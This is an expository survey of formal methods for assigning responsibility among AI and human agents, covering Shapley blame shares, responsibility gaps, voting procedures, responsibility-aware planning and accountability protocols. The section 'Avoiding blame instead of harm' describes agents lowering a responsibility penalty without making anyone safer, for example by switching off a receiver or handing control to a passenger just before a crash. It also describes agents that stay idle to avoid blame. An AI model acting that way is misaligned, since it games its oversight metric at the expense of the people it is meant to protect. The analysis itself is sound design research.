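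In a second simulation, four agents choose between two levels of a graph at each step, and the team succeeds if at least m of them choose the lower level. All four always choose the upper one. The definitions imply the following totals of blame, as multiples of the team's loss:

| Method | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
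| Banzhaf index | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average participation | 1 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

If any one of the four agents could have saved the team alone, marginal contribution assigns each of them the entire loss. If success required two agents, it assigns no blame to anyone, which is the same problem as with the fishermen. Only the Shapley value always gives shares that add up to exactly the whole loss.

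Investigators usually have to estimate agents' policies from records, so Triantafyllou and colleagues define "Blackstone consistency", which requires that uncertainty about the policies never increase an agent's blame. The name refers to the jurist who preferred letting ten guilty people escape to making one innocent person suffer. In the simulations, using the best estimate of the policies typically blamed an agent too much. The cautious versions of the methods never did, but the Shapley version assigned less total blame as uncertainty grew. Average participation stayed closest to the blame it would have assigned with full knowledge. The experiments used only two and four simulated agents, and they show how the methods behave but not whether people would accept the results.

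### What to assume about everyone else

Mu and Najib's values assume that everyone outside a group does their best to prevent the crash, though real drivers often don't. Triantafyllou and colleagues instead assume that outsiders keep to their actual policies while the group switches to its best one. In the snow, the first car alone could have reduced the probability of a crash by 0.8, the second by 0.4 and both by 0.88. The first car's share is the average of 0.8 and 0.48 (0.88 − 0.4), which is 0.64, the same as with Mu and Najib's values.

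The two methods always give the same Shapley shares if they measure the same outcome. Mu and Najib start with every agent at its best and switch the agents one at a time to what they actually did, while Triantafyllou and colleagues start with what the agents did and improve them one at a time. Each order in one method is therefore the reverse of an order in the other, with the same steps.

The choice of the best possible conduct as the standard does matter. Suppose the second car had the right of way, so that the law required only the first to brake. If we compare each car with lawful conduct, the second car did nothing wrong and gets 0. The first raised the probability of a crash from 0.2 to 1 and gets 0.8. Triantafyllou and colleagues mention judging agents by rules as an alternative to their approach, and the alternative seems the better starting point for road accidents.

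Some assumptions also make the shares less informative. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024) distinguishes a pessimistic version, in which an opponent who wants the system to fail controls the remaining states, from an optimistic one, in which a player who wants to keep the system safe controls them. In the optimistic version, all responsible parts of the system get the same share and the others get 0, so the shares can identify the responsible parts but can't rank them.

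### The cost of counting every group

An exact calculation needs a value for every group, and Mu and Najib's algorithm computes these values one by one. Each value takes only polynomial time and the algorithm needs little memory, but the number of groups doubles with each added car. Two cars have 4 groups, twenty have about a million, and forty have about 1.1 trillion. Baier and colleagues place the calculation of a share in #P, a class of problems that involve counting solutions, which can be much harder than finding one. Triantafyllou and colleagues list handling larger teams among the most important tasks for future work.

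Shares can often be computed or estimated from far fewer values. If the hundred fishermen are alike, only the size of a group matters, and 101 values are enough. Because a share is an average over orders, one can also estimate it from a random sample of them. When every contribution lies between 0 and 1, as it does for the probability of a crash, 10,000 random orders give a standard error of at most 0.005. For forty cars, this takes about 400,000 values instead of 1.1 trillion. An insurer could tolerate that error. Building a model of forty cars that everyone accepts would be harder than estimating the shares.

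### A strategy or a single crash

Mu and Najib compute shares from strategies, which may be random. Suppose the software in each car brakes with probability 1/2. The probability of a crash is then 0.48, and the shares are 0.28 for the first car and 0.08 for the second. Now suppose the first car brakes but slides on the snow, the second does not brake, and they crash. The shares stay the same, so the car that braked bears most of the responsibility.

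Such shares suit an engineer comparing versions of the software, because they cover everything each version might do, but they do not suit a court. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own work on a team's expected score, and suggest adding a causal analysis to explain particular outcomes. Baier and colleagues' causal shares depend on what actually happened. Each of the ten marksmen has a strategic share of 1/10, but the man with the live bullet has a causal share of 1.

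In the snow example, an investigator could replace the strategies with the recorded actions. The first car's share is then 0, because it braked. The second car's share is 0.08, because braking would have reduced the probability of a crash from 0.2 to 0.12. But the investigator also knows that the first car slid, which made the crash certain unless the second car stopped. The second car would have stopped with probability 0.4 if it had braked, so its share is now 0.4. As with Joe's cornfield, the share depends on whether we calculate it before or after the harm, and a court dividing the cost of this crash needs the share calculated afterwards.

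## When no individual is responsible

Methods for dividing responsibility assume that somebody deserves a share. Suppose a company that runs driverless cars releases a software update, and one of its cars then hits Alice. Everyone involved may deny responsibility, and their reasons may be quite different.

If forty engineers change a vehicle's braking code over three years without keeping good records, and the brakes then fail, one of them may well be at fault, but nobody can find out which. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about government officials. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who was responsible for a failure.

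Even when the records are perfect, there may be no individual who is responsible for a decision. Suppose three reviewers at a company vote on an update, two votes are enough to release it, and all three vote yes. Each can show that the company would have released it whatever she did. In *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) use the title phrase for group decisions for which no member is responsible. Philosophers also call such a case a responsibility void.

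The software may also have kept learning after release and developed behaviour that no human foresaw or controlled. This is the original meaning of "responsibility gap", although many writers use "gap" and "void" interchangeably. The gap would remain even with better records, which would help with the problem of many hands, or a different voting rule, which might help with the problem of no hands.

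### Matthias's argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, where control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary products, the instructions mark where control passes from the manufacturer to the user. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

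A learning machine fits neither description. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. The rover falls into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to go there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and the rover relied on data it had collected on Mars. In another example, a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Such lifts improve by trial and error, so some errors are part of how they work. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but not that the lift will behave well on a given day.

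Matthias adds that people often cannot supervise these machines, because the machines have better information or work too fast. He does not think society will give them up, so society has to find a way to deal with harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

The weak point of the argument is in a footnote, where Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He treats this as a separate matter, but the distinction is hard to maintain. Although nobody could foresee that this lift would strand this executive, the manufacturer could foresee that a lift that learns by trial and error would sometimes strand someone.

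### Is it really a gap, and can anyone fill it?

Harm for which nobody is responsible predates machine learning. Matthias himself describes a remote-controlled rover that cannot learn and falls into a hole during a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. The philosopher Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that technology creates any special responsibility gap, because there are several ways to hold someone responsible, and some remain available when others do not. For instance, we can demand an explanation or a repair from a firm that we do not blame. Peter Königs asked in 2022 why a gap would be a problem even if it existed. If nobody did wrong, it is not unjust that nobody is blamed, and insurance can compensate the victim.

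This is convincing for a lost rover. It is less convincing when the same harm keeps happening, but by then somebody has chosen to keep the machine running despite knowing the harm it causes, and that person is an obvious candidate for blame.

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that the real problem is control. In their view, a harm caused by an autonomous machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of someone such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator. The machine itself may lack enough control to keep its risks morally acceptable, a problem they call a control gap. Looking for a control gap has a considerable advantage over looking for a culprit, because an engineer can do it before anyone gets hurt.

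Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's idea of meaningful human control also concerns design, and it sets two conditions. The "tracking" condition requires the machine's behaviour to respond to relevant human reasons and to relevant facts in its environment. The "tracing" condition requires each outcome to be traceable to at least one person who understood what the machine could do and recognised their own moral responsibility for it. Neither condition requires anyone to watch the machine second by second, so Matthias's point about speed does not rule out meeting them. But a signature on a release form does not satisfy the tracing condition if the person who signed had no real idea how the software worked.

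Another remedy is for someone to accept responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a person of sufficiently high standing could agree to answer for a military robot, even if this agreement were their only connection to what the robot did. This guarantees that somebody will answer for the robot but gives that person no control over it, so Matthias's worry about injustice still applies unless they were free to refuse and can withdraw the robot from use.

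### Groups and machines as responsible agents

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that an organised group can be responsible even when no member is. Duijf and Van De Putte quote his warning that if we excuse groups, "the door will open to abuses".

Christian List extended the comparison to AI in 2021. A company can pursue goals, consider reasons and answer for what it does, even though it is not a human being. List tentatively concludes that an artificial system could also be a responsible moral agent under certain conditions, including the ability to make moral judgements and act on them. He would permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they function as moral agents or someone else has taken on the liability.

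Opponents doubt that a machine could meet such conditions, or that blaming it would achieve anything. Writing about military robots in 2007, Robert Sparrow argued that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that we cannot punish a machine that cannot suffer. A company cannot suffer either, but it has money to lose and members who care about losing it, while software has neither unless the law gives it assets of its own.

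Whether a machine's behaviour can show moral understanding depends on what that understanding requires. If it is the ability to recognise reasons, weigh them and change course in response to criticism, behaviour could be good evidence of it, but if it requires feelings such as guilt, behaviour alone may never be enough. The formal accounts do not help answer this, because they count anything that makes choices as an agent. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, apply the same definition to people and software, but they think that for now responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. People on both sides could accept this as a practical rule, since List's conditions also allow someone else to carry the liability.

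### Committees whose members all have an excuse

Responsibility voids can arise without machines. In *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), Braham and van Hees describe two friends who arrange to meet but forget to say whether at Grand Central Station or at Café Central. Both places are equally likely, and the friends go to different ones. Braham and van Hees hold that someone who contributed to an outcome is responsible for it only if they had another reasonable option that was less likely to contribute. Neither friend had such an option, so neither is responsible for their failure to meet.

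A more controversial case is the discursive dilemma, which arises in committees. In Duijf and Van De Putte's version, three people decide whether to interview a job candidate. They vote separately on whether she is a good researcher, is a good teacher and will do her administrative work, and they invite her if a majority says yes to each question. One member doubts her research, another her teaching and the third her administration. Every question gets two yes votes, so the committee invites a candidate whom every member would have rejected.

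Pettit concludes that no member is individually responsible for this decision. Braham and van Hees reply that every member is responsible, because each could have voted no on all three questions. They assume that it is reasonable for members to misreport their opinions. This should not be considered reasonable in a safety review, because a reviewer would then have to report faults she had not found to escape responsibility.

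Duijf and Van De Putte show that voids can arise even if members may vote dishonestly. In their example, three experts vote on whether a farm policy will create inequality among farmers, whether it will produce a food surplus, and whether society needs a surplus. The government adopts the policy if the majority expects no inequality and gives the same answer to the other two questions. All three experts say that the policy won't create inequality, that it will produce a surplus, and that society doesn't need one, so the government rejects the policy.

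Suppose the rejection was a mistake. An expert who did not know how her colleagues would vote had no clearly better way to prevent it. Denying that there would be a surplus would have helped if the majority saw no need for one, but done harm if the majority saw a need. Each expert therefore did what she could to avoid the rejection, and nobody is responsible for it. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that such responsibility voids cannot arise if a yes to a given question always counts in the same direction, as it does in the hiring case.

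Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure with at least three possible outcomes can avoid voids only if it allows fragmentation or has a dictator, someone who can bring about any outcome regardless of what the others do. As an example of fragmentation, suppose a hiring committee is tied between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair's vote gives Ben the job. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for a social choice theorist getting the job, but not for a man getting it. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie.

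They would accept fragmentation, because voids could let the managers behind a corporate disaster escape responsibility. But fragmentation can have awkward results. By their test, people who voted for Ralph Nader in Florida in 2000 were responsible for George W. Bush's victory, since a vote for Al Gore would have been less likely to contribute to it. The theorem also shows only that some combination of choices will produce one of the two problems, not how often either arises.

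### Which procedures have no gap?

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) uses the stricter test of strategic responsibility, under which an agent is responsible only if it could at some point have guaranteed a different outcome. A procedure has a gap if it can end in an outcome for which no single agent is responsible. It allows diffusion of responsibility if it can end in an outcome for which two or more agents are responsible, which lets each of them blame the others.

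One example is the rule for launching Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The President must order the launch, and two officers must then turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. All three people are responsible for a launch, because each could have prevented it. Nobody is responsible if the missiles stay in their silos, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch alone. This gap in responsibility is surely desirable for nuclear weapons.

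For yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows all the earlier moves, Naumov and Tao prove that the procedures without gaps are exactly the "elected dictatorships", in which every possible course of events includes a step where one agent can guarantee either answer. Suppose a procedure has no gaps, and Ann is the first agent who can guarantee an answer, for example a no. Nobody else can guarantee a yes at that step, since the two guarantees would conflict. If Ann couldn't guarantee a yes either, she could pursue the no while the others' choices kept her from ever being able to guarantee a yes. The answer would then be no, and nobody would ever have been able to guarantee a yes. That would be a gap, so Ann must be able to guarantee both answers.

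The dictator may prefer to hide their power. In another example, a dean can either decide a question or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member is ever responsible, because none can guarantee a result. The dean is always responsible, even when the committee decides, because he could have chosen the other answer himself. However, the theorem holds only when there are two possible answers. If "maybe" is a third, one agent may be able to prevent any particular answer without being able to guarantee each one, and the procedure then has neither a responsibility gap nor a dictator.

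Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove a similar result for procedures in which agents move one at a time. Every such procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship, and if it has only two agents, one of them is a dictator from the start. But a procedure with a dictator can still have diffusion. The US Congress, treated as one agent, is a dictator in this sense, because it can kill a bill or pass it over the President's veto. Yet if Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure.

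Together, the two theorems imply that a yes-or-no procedure without diffusion always makes exactly one agent responsible if agents act one at a time. A secret majority vote also avoids diffusion, but only because it makes nobody responsible.

### Hidden information and bad outcomes

Responsibility gaps also arise when agents lack knowledge. In 2017, two candidates for Northumberland County Council in England tied and drew straws for the seat. In Naumov and Tao's version, Alice holds the straws and Bob picks one. Like the driver facing the truck, Bob had a move that would have led to a different outcome but could not tell which one it was. Naumov and Tao excuse both Bob and the driver because they hold an agent responsible only if the agent also knew how to guarantee a different outcome.

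With this requirement, gap-free procedures and elected dictatorships no longer match exactly. A procedure has no gap if, on every course of events, some agent at some step knows how to guarantee either answer. A weaker condition is necessary but not sufficient. It requires that some agent know how to guarantee one answer and have the power to guarantee the other, perhaps without knowing how. If Bob may also concede the seat, for example, he meets the weaker condition, since he knows how to lose and one of the straws would let him win. But if he draws the losing straw, nobody knew how to prevent that, so the gap remains.

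Jiang and Naumov look for a responsible agent only when the outcome is bad, which makes gaps easier to avoid. If the fish in a river die only when two factories both pollute it, each factory can save them, so responsibility is diffused between the factories but there is no gap, even though neither is a dictator.

Making agents act in turn can also close a responsibility gap. In Jiang and Naumov's example, Ann, Bob and Charles are on a salsa team that must send a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour to an opening ceremony. If they all choose their costumes independently, nobody can guarantee a match. If Ann chooses first, either man can match her, so both are responsible if the team fails. If she chooses last, she can match either man, so she alone is responsible.

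But a procedure can avoid both problems and still pick out the wrong person. Naumov's uncle braked for a yellow light, and a lorry that could not stop in time hit his car from behind and broke his neck. In Jiang and Naumov's model, only the uncle is responsible for the crash, because he could have prevented it by driving on.

Some responsibility gaps remain whatever order the agents decide in. Suppose each factory now has 20 kilograms of pollutant, 15 kilograms will kill the fish, and factory A decides before factory B. If A pollutes, neither factory is responsible for the deaths, because B can no longer save the fish and A could not have guaranteed their survival, since B might have polluted anyway. But if A had held back, B would have been responsible for any deaths. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) therefore calls A "second-order" responsible, meaning responsible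 for the gap.

*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* had already shown that higher orders of responsibility can close every gap. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents act once each, n orders are enough. But higher-order responsibility is a roundabout way to describe a factory that dumped a lethal dose. Under Parker and colleagues' definition of contributive responsibility, factory A is simply responsible for the deaths.

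Testing a procedure for gaps can be very hard when a compact formula describes the procedure. The software has to check that for every combination of actions with a bad outcome, there is an agent with an alternative that would have prevented the outcome for every choice the later agents could make. Jiang and Naumov prove that this problem is complete for Π₃, a class of questions with the same "for every, there is, for every" structure. Ruling out diffusion is complete for Π₂, which has one layer fewer, and so is ruling out gaps and diffusion together. Ruling out both is therefore easier, in this sense, than ruling out gaps alone. Each further order of responsibility adds two layers. A committee of five casting yes-or-no votes is still easy to check, because there are only 32 combinations of votes.

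### Redesigning an approval vote

The company's review of its software update is small enough to check by hand. An engineer, a safety officer and an operations manager vote at the same time, and the company releases the update if at least two vote yes. No reviewer alone can guarantee either result, so under the strict test no individual is responsible in any of the eight possible combinations of votes.

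Suppose instead that the engineer, the safety officer and the manager vote openly, in that order, and a dangerous update gets through. If the engineer and the safety officer both approved it, nobody is responsible. If only the safety officer voted no, the manager alone is responsible. If only the engineer voted no, the other two are both responsible, since either could have stopped the release. Voting in turn therefore narrows the responsibility gap but introduces diffusion.

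The company can close the gap completely by letting the engineer choose which of the other two reviewers will decide. The chosen reviewer is then solely responsible, whatever the result. The engineer is not responsible, because she cannot guarantee what her colleague will do. This arrangement is an elected dictatorship in which no one is a dictator at the outset. But the reviewers no longer share power over the decision. The engineer controls only who makes it, the colleague she chooses controls the result, and the third reviewer controls nothing.

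That has a cost in safety. Suppose each reviewer misjudges an update 10% of the time, independently of the others:

| Procedure | Responsible for releasing a dangerous update | Responsible for refusing a safe one | Chance of releasing a dangerous update | Chance of refusing a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, all at once | nobody | nobody | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| A veto for each reviewer, all at once | all three | nobody | 0.1% | 27.1% |
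| Engineer chooses who decides | the decider | the decider | 10% | 10% |

The design without gaps lets through more than three times as many dangerous updates as the majority vote. Braham and van Hees make a similar objection to dictators in general, who forgo the knowledge other participants would bring. The decider could reduce her error rate to 2.8% by asking both colleagues and always following the majority. She would still be responsible, because she would be free to overrule them. But the company would have lost its guarantee that one person's mistake cannot release a dangerous update.

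If the company is worried only about dangerous releases, vetoes are better because they leave no responsibility gap for those releases. However, they block more than a quarter of safe updates and let the three reviewers blame one another afterwards.

The company can keep the majority vote if it accepts Braham and van Hees's test and records how each reviewer voted. Under that test, every reviewer who voted yes is responsible for the release, because her vote contributed to it and a no vote would have been less likely to contribute.

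## Using responsibility before anything goes wrong

The company redesigned its approval vote before a dangerous update had hurt anyone. Engineers can also use the formal accounts before any harm occurs. Before it moves, a car can work out what it might later be responsible for, and a designer can decide in advance which agent gets a task and who has to report on it.

### Planning without knowing the others' plans

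An investigator who asks whether blue could have prevented a crash already knows what red did, but blue has to choose without knowing this. Parker and colleagues therefore say that an agent "anticipates" responsibility for an outcome if its plan would make it responsible in at least one possible case. A case consists of a starting situation the agent cannot rule out and any set of plans the other agents might follow. The agent does not need to estimate how likely each case is.

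Planning software can check blue's plan for passive responsibility (allowing something that one could have prevented) by running two copies of the junction side by side. Red does the same thing in both. Blue follows its intended plan in the first copy and any other plan in the second. If the software finds a case in which only the first copy ends in a crash, blue's intended plan risks passive responsibility.

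This check is NP-complete. It also covers contributive responsibility, because Parker and colleagues prove that any plan that risks one kind of responsibility risks the other. Contributive responsibility gave the best verdicts in the cliff example, and although it is harder to check after the event, it is no harder to check beforehand.

Anticipating responsibility can also coordinate agents that cannot communicate. Suppose two robots stand beside different tables, and both tables must be lifted, which neither robot can guarantee alone. A robot that lifts its own table can never be responsible for a failure, but a robot that stands idle could be, if the other lifts its table. If each robot avoids the risk of being responsible, both tables are lifted.

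Parker and colleagues prove that, for any shared goal, if every agent's plan is free of anticipated passive responsibility for failure, the group reaches the goal unless the goal was impossible. This holds because any set of plans that would succeed still succeeds as the agents switch, one at a time, to their responsibility-free plans. If a switch caused failure, the agent that switched could have prevented it by keeping its old plan, so its new plan would not be responsibility-free.

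The theorem does not guarantee that such plans exist. At the junction, suppose both cars must cross safely within two rounds. If blue goes at once, it may hit a red car that also goes at once, when waiting a round would have worked. If blue waits a round, it may hit a red car that also waited, when going at once would have worked. If blue never goes, it may miss a chance to cross safely. Every plan carries a risk, so the cars can't use the theorem to decide who goes first and still need a traffic rule or a radio.

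Parker and colleagues also prove that an agent always has a plan that avoids any risk of knowingly active responsibility for a bad outcome, and suggest that this could be a step towards provably safe agents. It would be a small step, because neither car is actively responsible when both drive on at the junction. A car could therefore pass this test and still crash repeatedly.

### Doing the best the situation allows

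A plan in this model is a fixed list of actions. De Giacomo and colleagues work with strategies, which can react to events, and consider one agent facing an "environment" that contains everything else. The designer writes down the agent's goal and what the environment might do. The robot that looks after a plant, which may also get rain, can then have three kinds of good strategy:

- A winning strategy reaches the goal whatever the environment does. If the plant needs water at least once, watering it in the morning is a winning strategy.
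- A dominant strategy succeeds in every case in which any strategy would. If the plant must stay dry, never watering it is dominant, although rain may still spoil the result.
- A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy improves on in some cases without doing worse in others. If the plant needs water exactly once, watering it only in the morning and never watering it are both best-effort strategies.

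De Giacomo and colleagues prove that a strategy carries no risk of passive responsibility for failure exactly when it is dominant, and no risk of inexcusable passive responsibility exactly when it is a best-effort strategy. A best-effort strategy always exists, and if a dominant or winning strategy exists, every best-effort strategy is dominant or winning, respectively. A designer can therefore always ask for a best-effort strategy and get the strongest guarantee available.

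To find such a strategy, software translates the goal and the description of the environment into a game on a diagram of states. It works backwards from the states that count as success, marking the states from which the agent can force success and those from which success is only possible. The strategy forces success from the first group and keeps it possible from the second. Finding it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, the same as finding a winning strategy. The work is theoretical, and De Giacomo and colleagues leave the case of several such agents to future research.

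Because best effort doesn't take probabilities into account, it can be a low standard in some environments. If the plant needs water exactly once, a robot in a desert could leave it dry every day and still be making its best effort, because it might have rained. The designer could leave rain out of the description, but then the robot would have no strategy for a day when it does rain.

### Trading reward against responsibility

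Mu and Najib do use probabilities. Their agents maximise

expected payoff − λ × degree of responsibility,

where the designer chooses λ, the price of responsibility. The degree is the agent's Shapley share for a bad outcome. Mu and Najib then look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies such that no agent can do better by changing only its own.

Their example of the two cars on the snow shows the effect. When the cars brake, they fail to stop with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6. Suppose that each car gains 5 from the time it saves by driving on and loses 5 in a crash, and that λ is 10. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the first car.

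| First car | Second car | Chance of a crash | Payoffs | Responsibility | Payoffs minus the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | Drives on | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.64, 0.24 | −6.4, −2.4 |
| Brakes | Drives on | 0.2 | −1, 4 | 0, 0.08 | −1, 3.2 |
| Drives on | Brakes | 0.6 | 2, −3 | 0.48, 0 | −2.8, −3 |
| Brakes | Brakes | 0.12 | −0.6, −0.6 | 0, 0 | −0.6, −0.6 |

Without the penalty, each car does better to drive on regardless of what the other does, so both drive on and crash. With the penalty, the first car does better to brake regardless of what the second does. The second still drives on, and the chance of a crash falls from 1 to 0.2. The penalty changes the behaviour of the car with the better brakes, which can do more to reduce the danger. λ would have to exceed 57.5 to make the second car brake too, and the chance of a crash would fall only to 0.12.

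Mu and Najib's example has an equilibrium in which the cars brake with probabilities 0.42 and 0.625, but its figures are unreliable. Mu and Najib assign the first car zero responsibility regardless of its action, although their definition gives it 0.64 when neither car brakes. The method doesn't depend on this example. They also provide a logic in which a designer can set a limit, such as a maximum of 0.1 on the first car's responsibility for a crash, and software can check whether given strategies respect it. They prove that this check needs only a polynomial amount of memory, as does finding an equilibrium when the outcome is reaching or avoiding certain states.

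An equilibrium describes traffic in which every car takes responsibility into account. Suppose instead that a person who never brakes drives the first car. The second car then scores −2.4 for driving on and −3 for braking, so it drives on. If a crash does 10 worth of damage to bystanders, braking would spare them 4 on average, at a loss of only 3 to the second car. The second car still drives on because the Shapley value assigns most of the responsibility to the other driver, so braking would reduce its own penalty by only 2.4. If it had to count all the expected damage to bystanders, it would score −9 for braking and −10 for driving on, so it would brake.

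Splitting a bill requires dividing responsibility among the agents, but dividing it gives each agent less reason to prevent the harm. For controlling a car, penalizing the expected harm seems better than penalizing a share of the responsibility for it.

### Avoiding blame instead of harm

A designer who penalises responsibility rewards anything that lowers it, including behaviour that makes nobody safer. For example, under Naumov and Tao's definition, the driver who could not tell how fast the truck was going was not to blame, so software could minimise this kind of blame by switching off its radio receiver. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame has a similar fault if it uses the agent's own beliefs.

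Passive responsibility is harder to escape in this way. It depends on what would have prevented the crash, so a car that does not know the truck's speed risks being passively responsible whether it slows down or accelerates. Under the more lenient inexcusable version, the car has an excuse, as the driver did. To fix this, the model can start before the car decides whether to listen. The car then has no excuse for leaving the receiver off, because listening and then choosing the right move is better than either guess. Neither Parker and colleagues' fixed plans nor De Giacomo and colleagues' strategies can represent this choice as they stand, because the plans cannot react to a signal and the strategies assume that the agent sees everything the environment does.

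A car might also hand control to its passenger a second before a crash. If responsibility depends only on who had the task of driving at the moment of impact, the car is not responsible. Under the passive definition it is responsible, because it could have braked instead, given that the passenger did nothing. It is also strategically responsible if the definition covers the whole journey and the car could have guaranteed safety earlier.

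But an agent that never had such a guarantee can still pass a decision on without becoming strategically responsible, as the engineer did when she chose which colleague would decide on the software update. She is, however, contributively responsible when a dangerous update gets through, because her choice and her colleague's approval were together enough to release it, and the approval alone was not.

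Mu and Najib's penalty also shrinks for each agent as more agents share the responsibility. Suppose helping to push the heavy car off the cliff is worth 2 to each man, and λ is 10. If three men push, each has a third of the responsibility and a penalty of 3.3, so each would do better to stand aside. If ten men push, each has a penalty of only 1, so none has a reason to stop. Anticipated passive responsibility doesn't shrink like this, because each man must allow for the possibility that exactly one other man will push.

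The definitions that are hardest to evade can have the opposite fault of encouraging agents to do nothing. At the junction, staying put is the only plan that carries no risk of passive responsibility for a crash. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) report earlier findings that people who expect to be held to account become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. They attribute this to human psychology and think that rational software built to reason about accountability should not have the problem. The car at the junction suggests otherwise, since it stays put for purely logical reasons.

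The car's responsibility therefore needs to cover failing to arrive as well as crashing. But simply listing an agent's failures can mislead. Suppose a delivery robot stays in its depot when it could have reached either of two customers in time, but not both. The list would include both failures because the robot could have prevented either one, even though no strategy would have prevented both. Parker and colleagues noticed this problem in their 2024 work on agents with several values, where they define responsibility relative to a particular alternative strategy. None of these papers reports a test on a working agent, so it is unclear how often software would find such loopholes in practice.

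### Giving tasks to agents that can do them

Planning cannot help an agent complete a task that is beyond its abilities. Whoever assigns tasks should therefore first check that the agent can do them, and the logic of strategic power provides a test.

Yazdanpanah et al. (2020) built this test into a model called TasCore. Earlier logical methods assumed that agents had full information, and gave each task to a single agent. TasCore allows for incomplete information, gives tasks to groups as well, and attaches responsibility to each task. For example, suppose agent A can correct a database entry but doesn't know the right value, and agent C knows the value but can't write to the database. Neither should get the task alone, but they can take it on together if C has a way to tell A the value.

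Now suppose that A does know the correct value and that A, B and C share the database, but only A can write this value. Each agent is out of action 10% of the time, independently of the others, so A corrects an error 90% of the time. When it does, its degree of responsibility for the correction is 1, because no other agent could have made it. If the designer lets B write the value too, the correction fails only when both A and B are out of action, so it succeeds 99% of the time. When both write the correct value, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

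Chockler and Halpern propose using degree of responsibility to measure fault tolerance, and recommend that no component have a high degree. They also apply it to the states of a verified model. If a proof that something eventually happens depends on a single state, that state has a degree of 1. If any one of three states would be enough, each has a degree of 1/3.

The degree can hide a shared weakness, though. If A and B both need a network that is down 5% of the time, adding writers cannot raise the success rate above 95%. An engineer will see this only if the model has a variable for the network, which then has a degree of 1.

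Overlapping responsibility can also make the system worse than A alone:

- **Waiting for each other.** Suppose that, when working, each agent leaves an error to the other half the time. Each then acts 45% of the time, and the chance of a correction is 1 − 0.55², or about 70%. Two agents do worse than a single attentive one as soon as each leaves more than about 24% of errors to the other.
- **Undoing each other's work.** In Parker and colleagues' planning model, if one action would make a fact true and another would make it false at the same moment, the fact stays as it was. Suppose both agents try to set the value, but B works from outdated data 20% of the time and tries to keep the error in place. The chance of a correction falls to 81%. Adding B does harm whenever its data are outdated more than 10% of the time.
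- **Doing the job twice.** Two robots that each make sure a plant gets water may drown it.

In all these cases the degree is still 1/2 whenever both agents write the correct value, so it doesn't show whether they are well coordinated. Coordination depends on how the designer divides the duty. A better arrangement makes A responsible for the correction and has B step in only if A has not made it. If B has correct data and notices A's failures 95% of the time, errors get corrected 98.6% of the time, and the two never write at once.

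The designer also has to check how many tasks B is backing up. If A can write two values and fails while both are wrong, B may be able to correct either in time but not both. Testing B's ability on each task separately would miss this, as it would for the robot with two customers.

### Who must explain what to whom

B can take over from A only if it finds out that A has failed. Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio, in *Accountability, Responsibility and Robustness in Agent Organizations*, make this exchange of information part of the design. They use "accountability" in a wider sense than the junction paper. For them it is a relation that exists before anything goes wrong, and it concerns the duty to explain, not the duty to succeed. They write it as

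A(x, y, r, u),

which means that x, the account-giver, must answer to y, the account-taker, about condition u once condition r holds. The relation gives y permission to ask and obliges x to reply, but it does not oblige x to achieve u.

In the database, agent A might be accountable to B for correcting a value once someone has reported an error. After each event, the system works out what remains of r and u. B can ask A for an account only after an error has been reported. If A corrects the value, its account is the record of the correction. If A loses its permission to write, it can no longer make the correction and must disclose the event that prevented it. B can then correct the value itself or pass the account on to someone who can restore the permission. For exceptions that the designer marks as critical, the system requests the account automatically.

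A second relation, R(x, q), records that x accepts being in a position to bring about q. Baldoni and colleagues require the two relations to "fit", so that whoever must give an account of a result has also accepted responsibility for something that would complete it. A designer can check this before the system runs. But R is only a declaration and does not show that the agent is able to bring about q, so checking the fit cannot replace the ability test.

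The advantage over ordinary rules comes after a failure. Baldoni and colleagues point out that MOISE, a framework for organising software agents, keeps giving the same obligation to the agent that failed to meet it. Repeating the obligation is useless if A has lost its permission to write. A penalty doesn't help either, because it doesn't show what went wrong.

Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2017), in *ADOPT JaCaMo*, had already designed a protocol for agents in such an organisation, and used model checking to show that it satisfies their principles of accountability. In Cranefield and Oren's summary of these principles, an agent joins by taking a role whose powers it knows in advance, is accountable only for goals it has accepted, and may state which resources it needs. If an ill-informed agent asks for too few resources and the organisation accepts, the agent is accountable even if the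 goal was impossible, because it had declared the goal possible.

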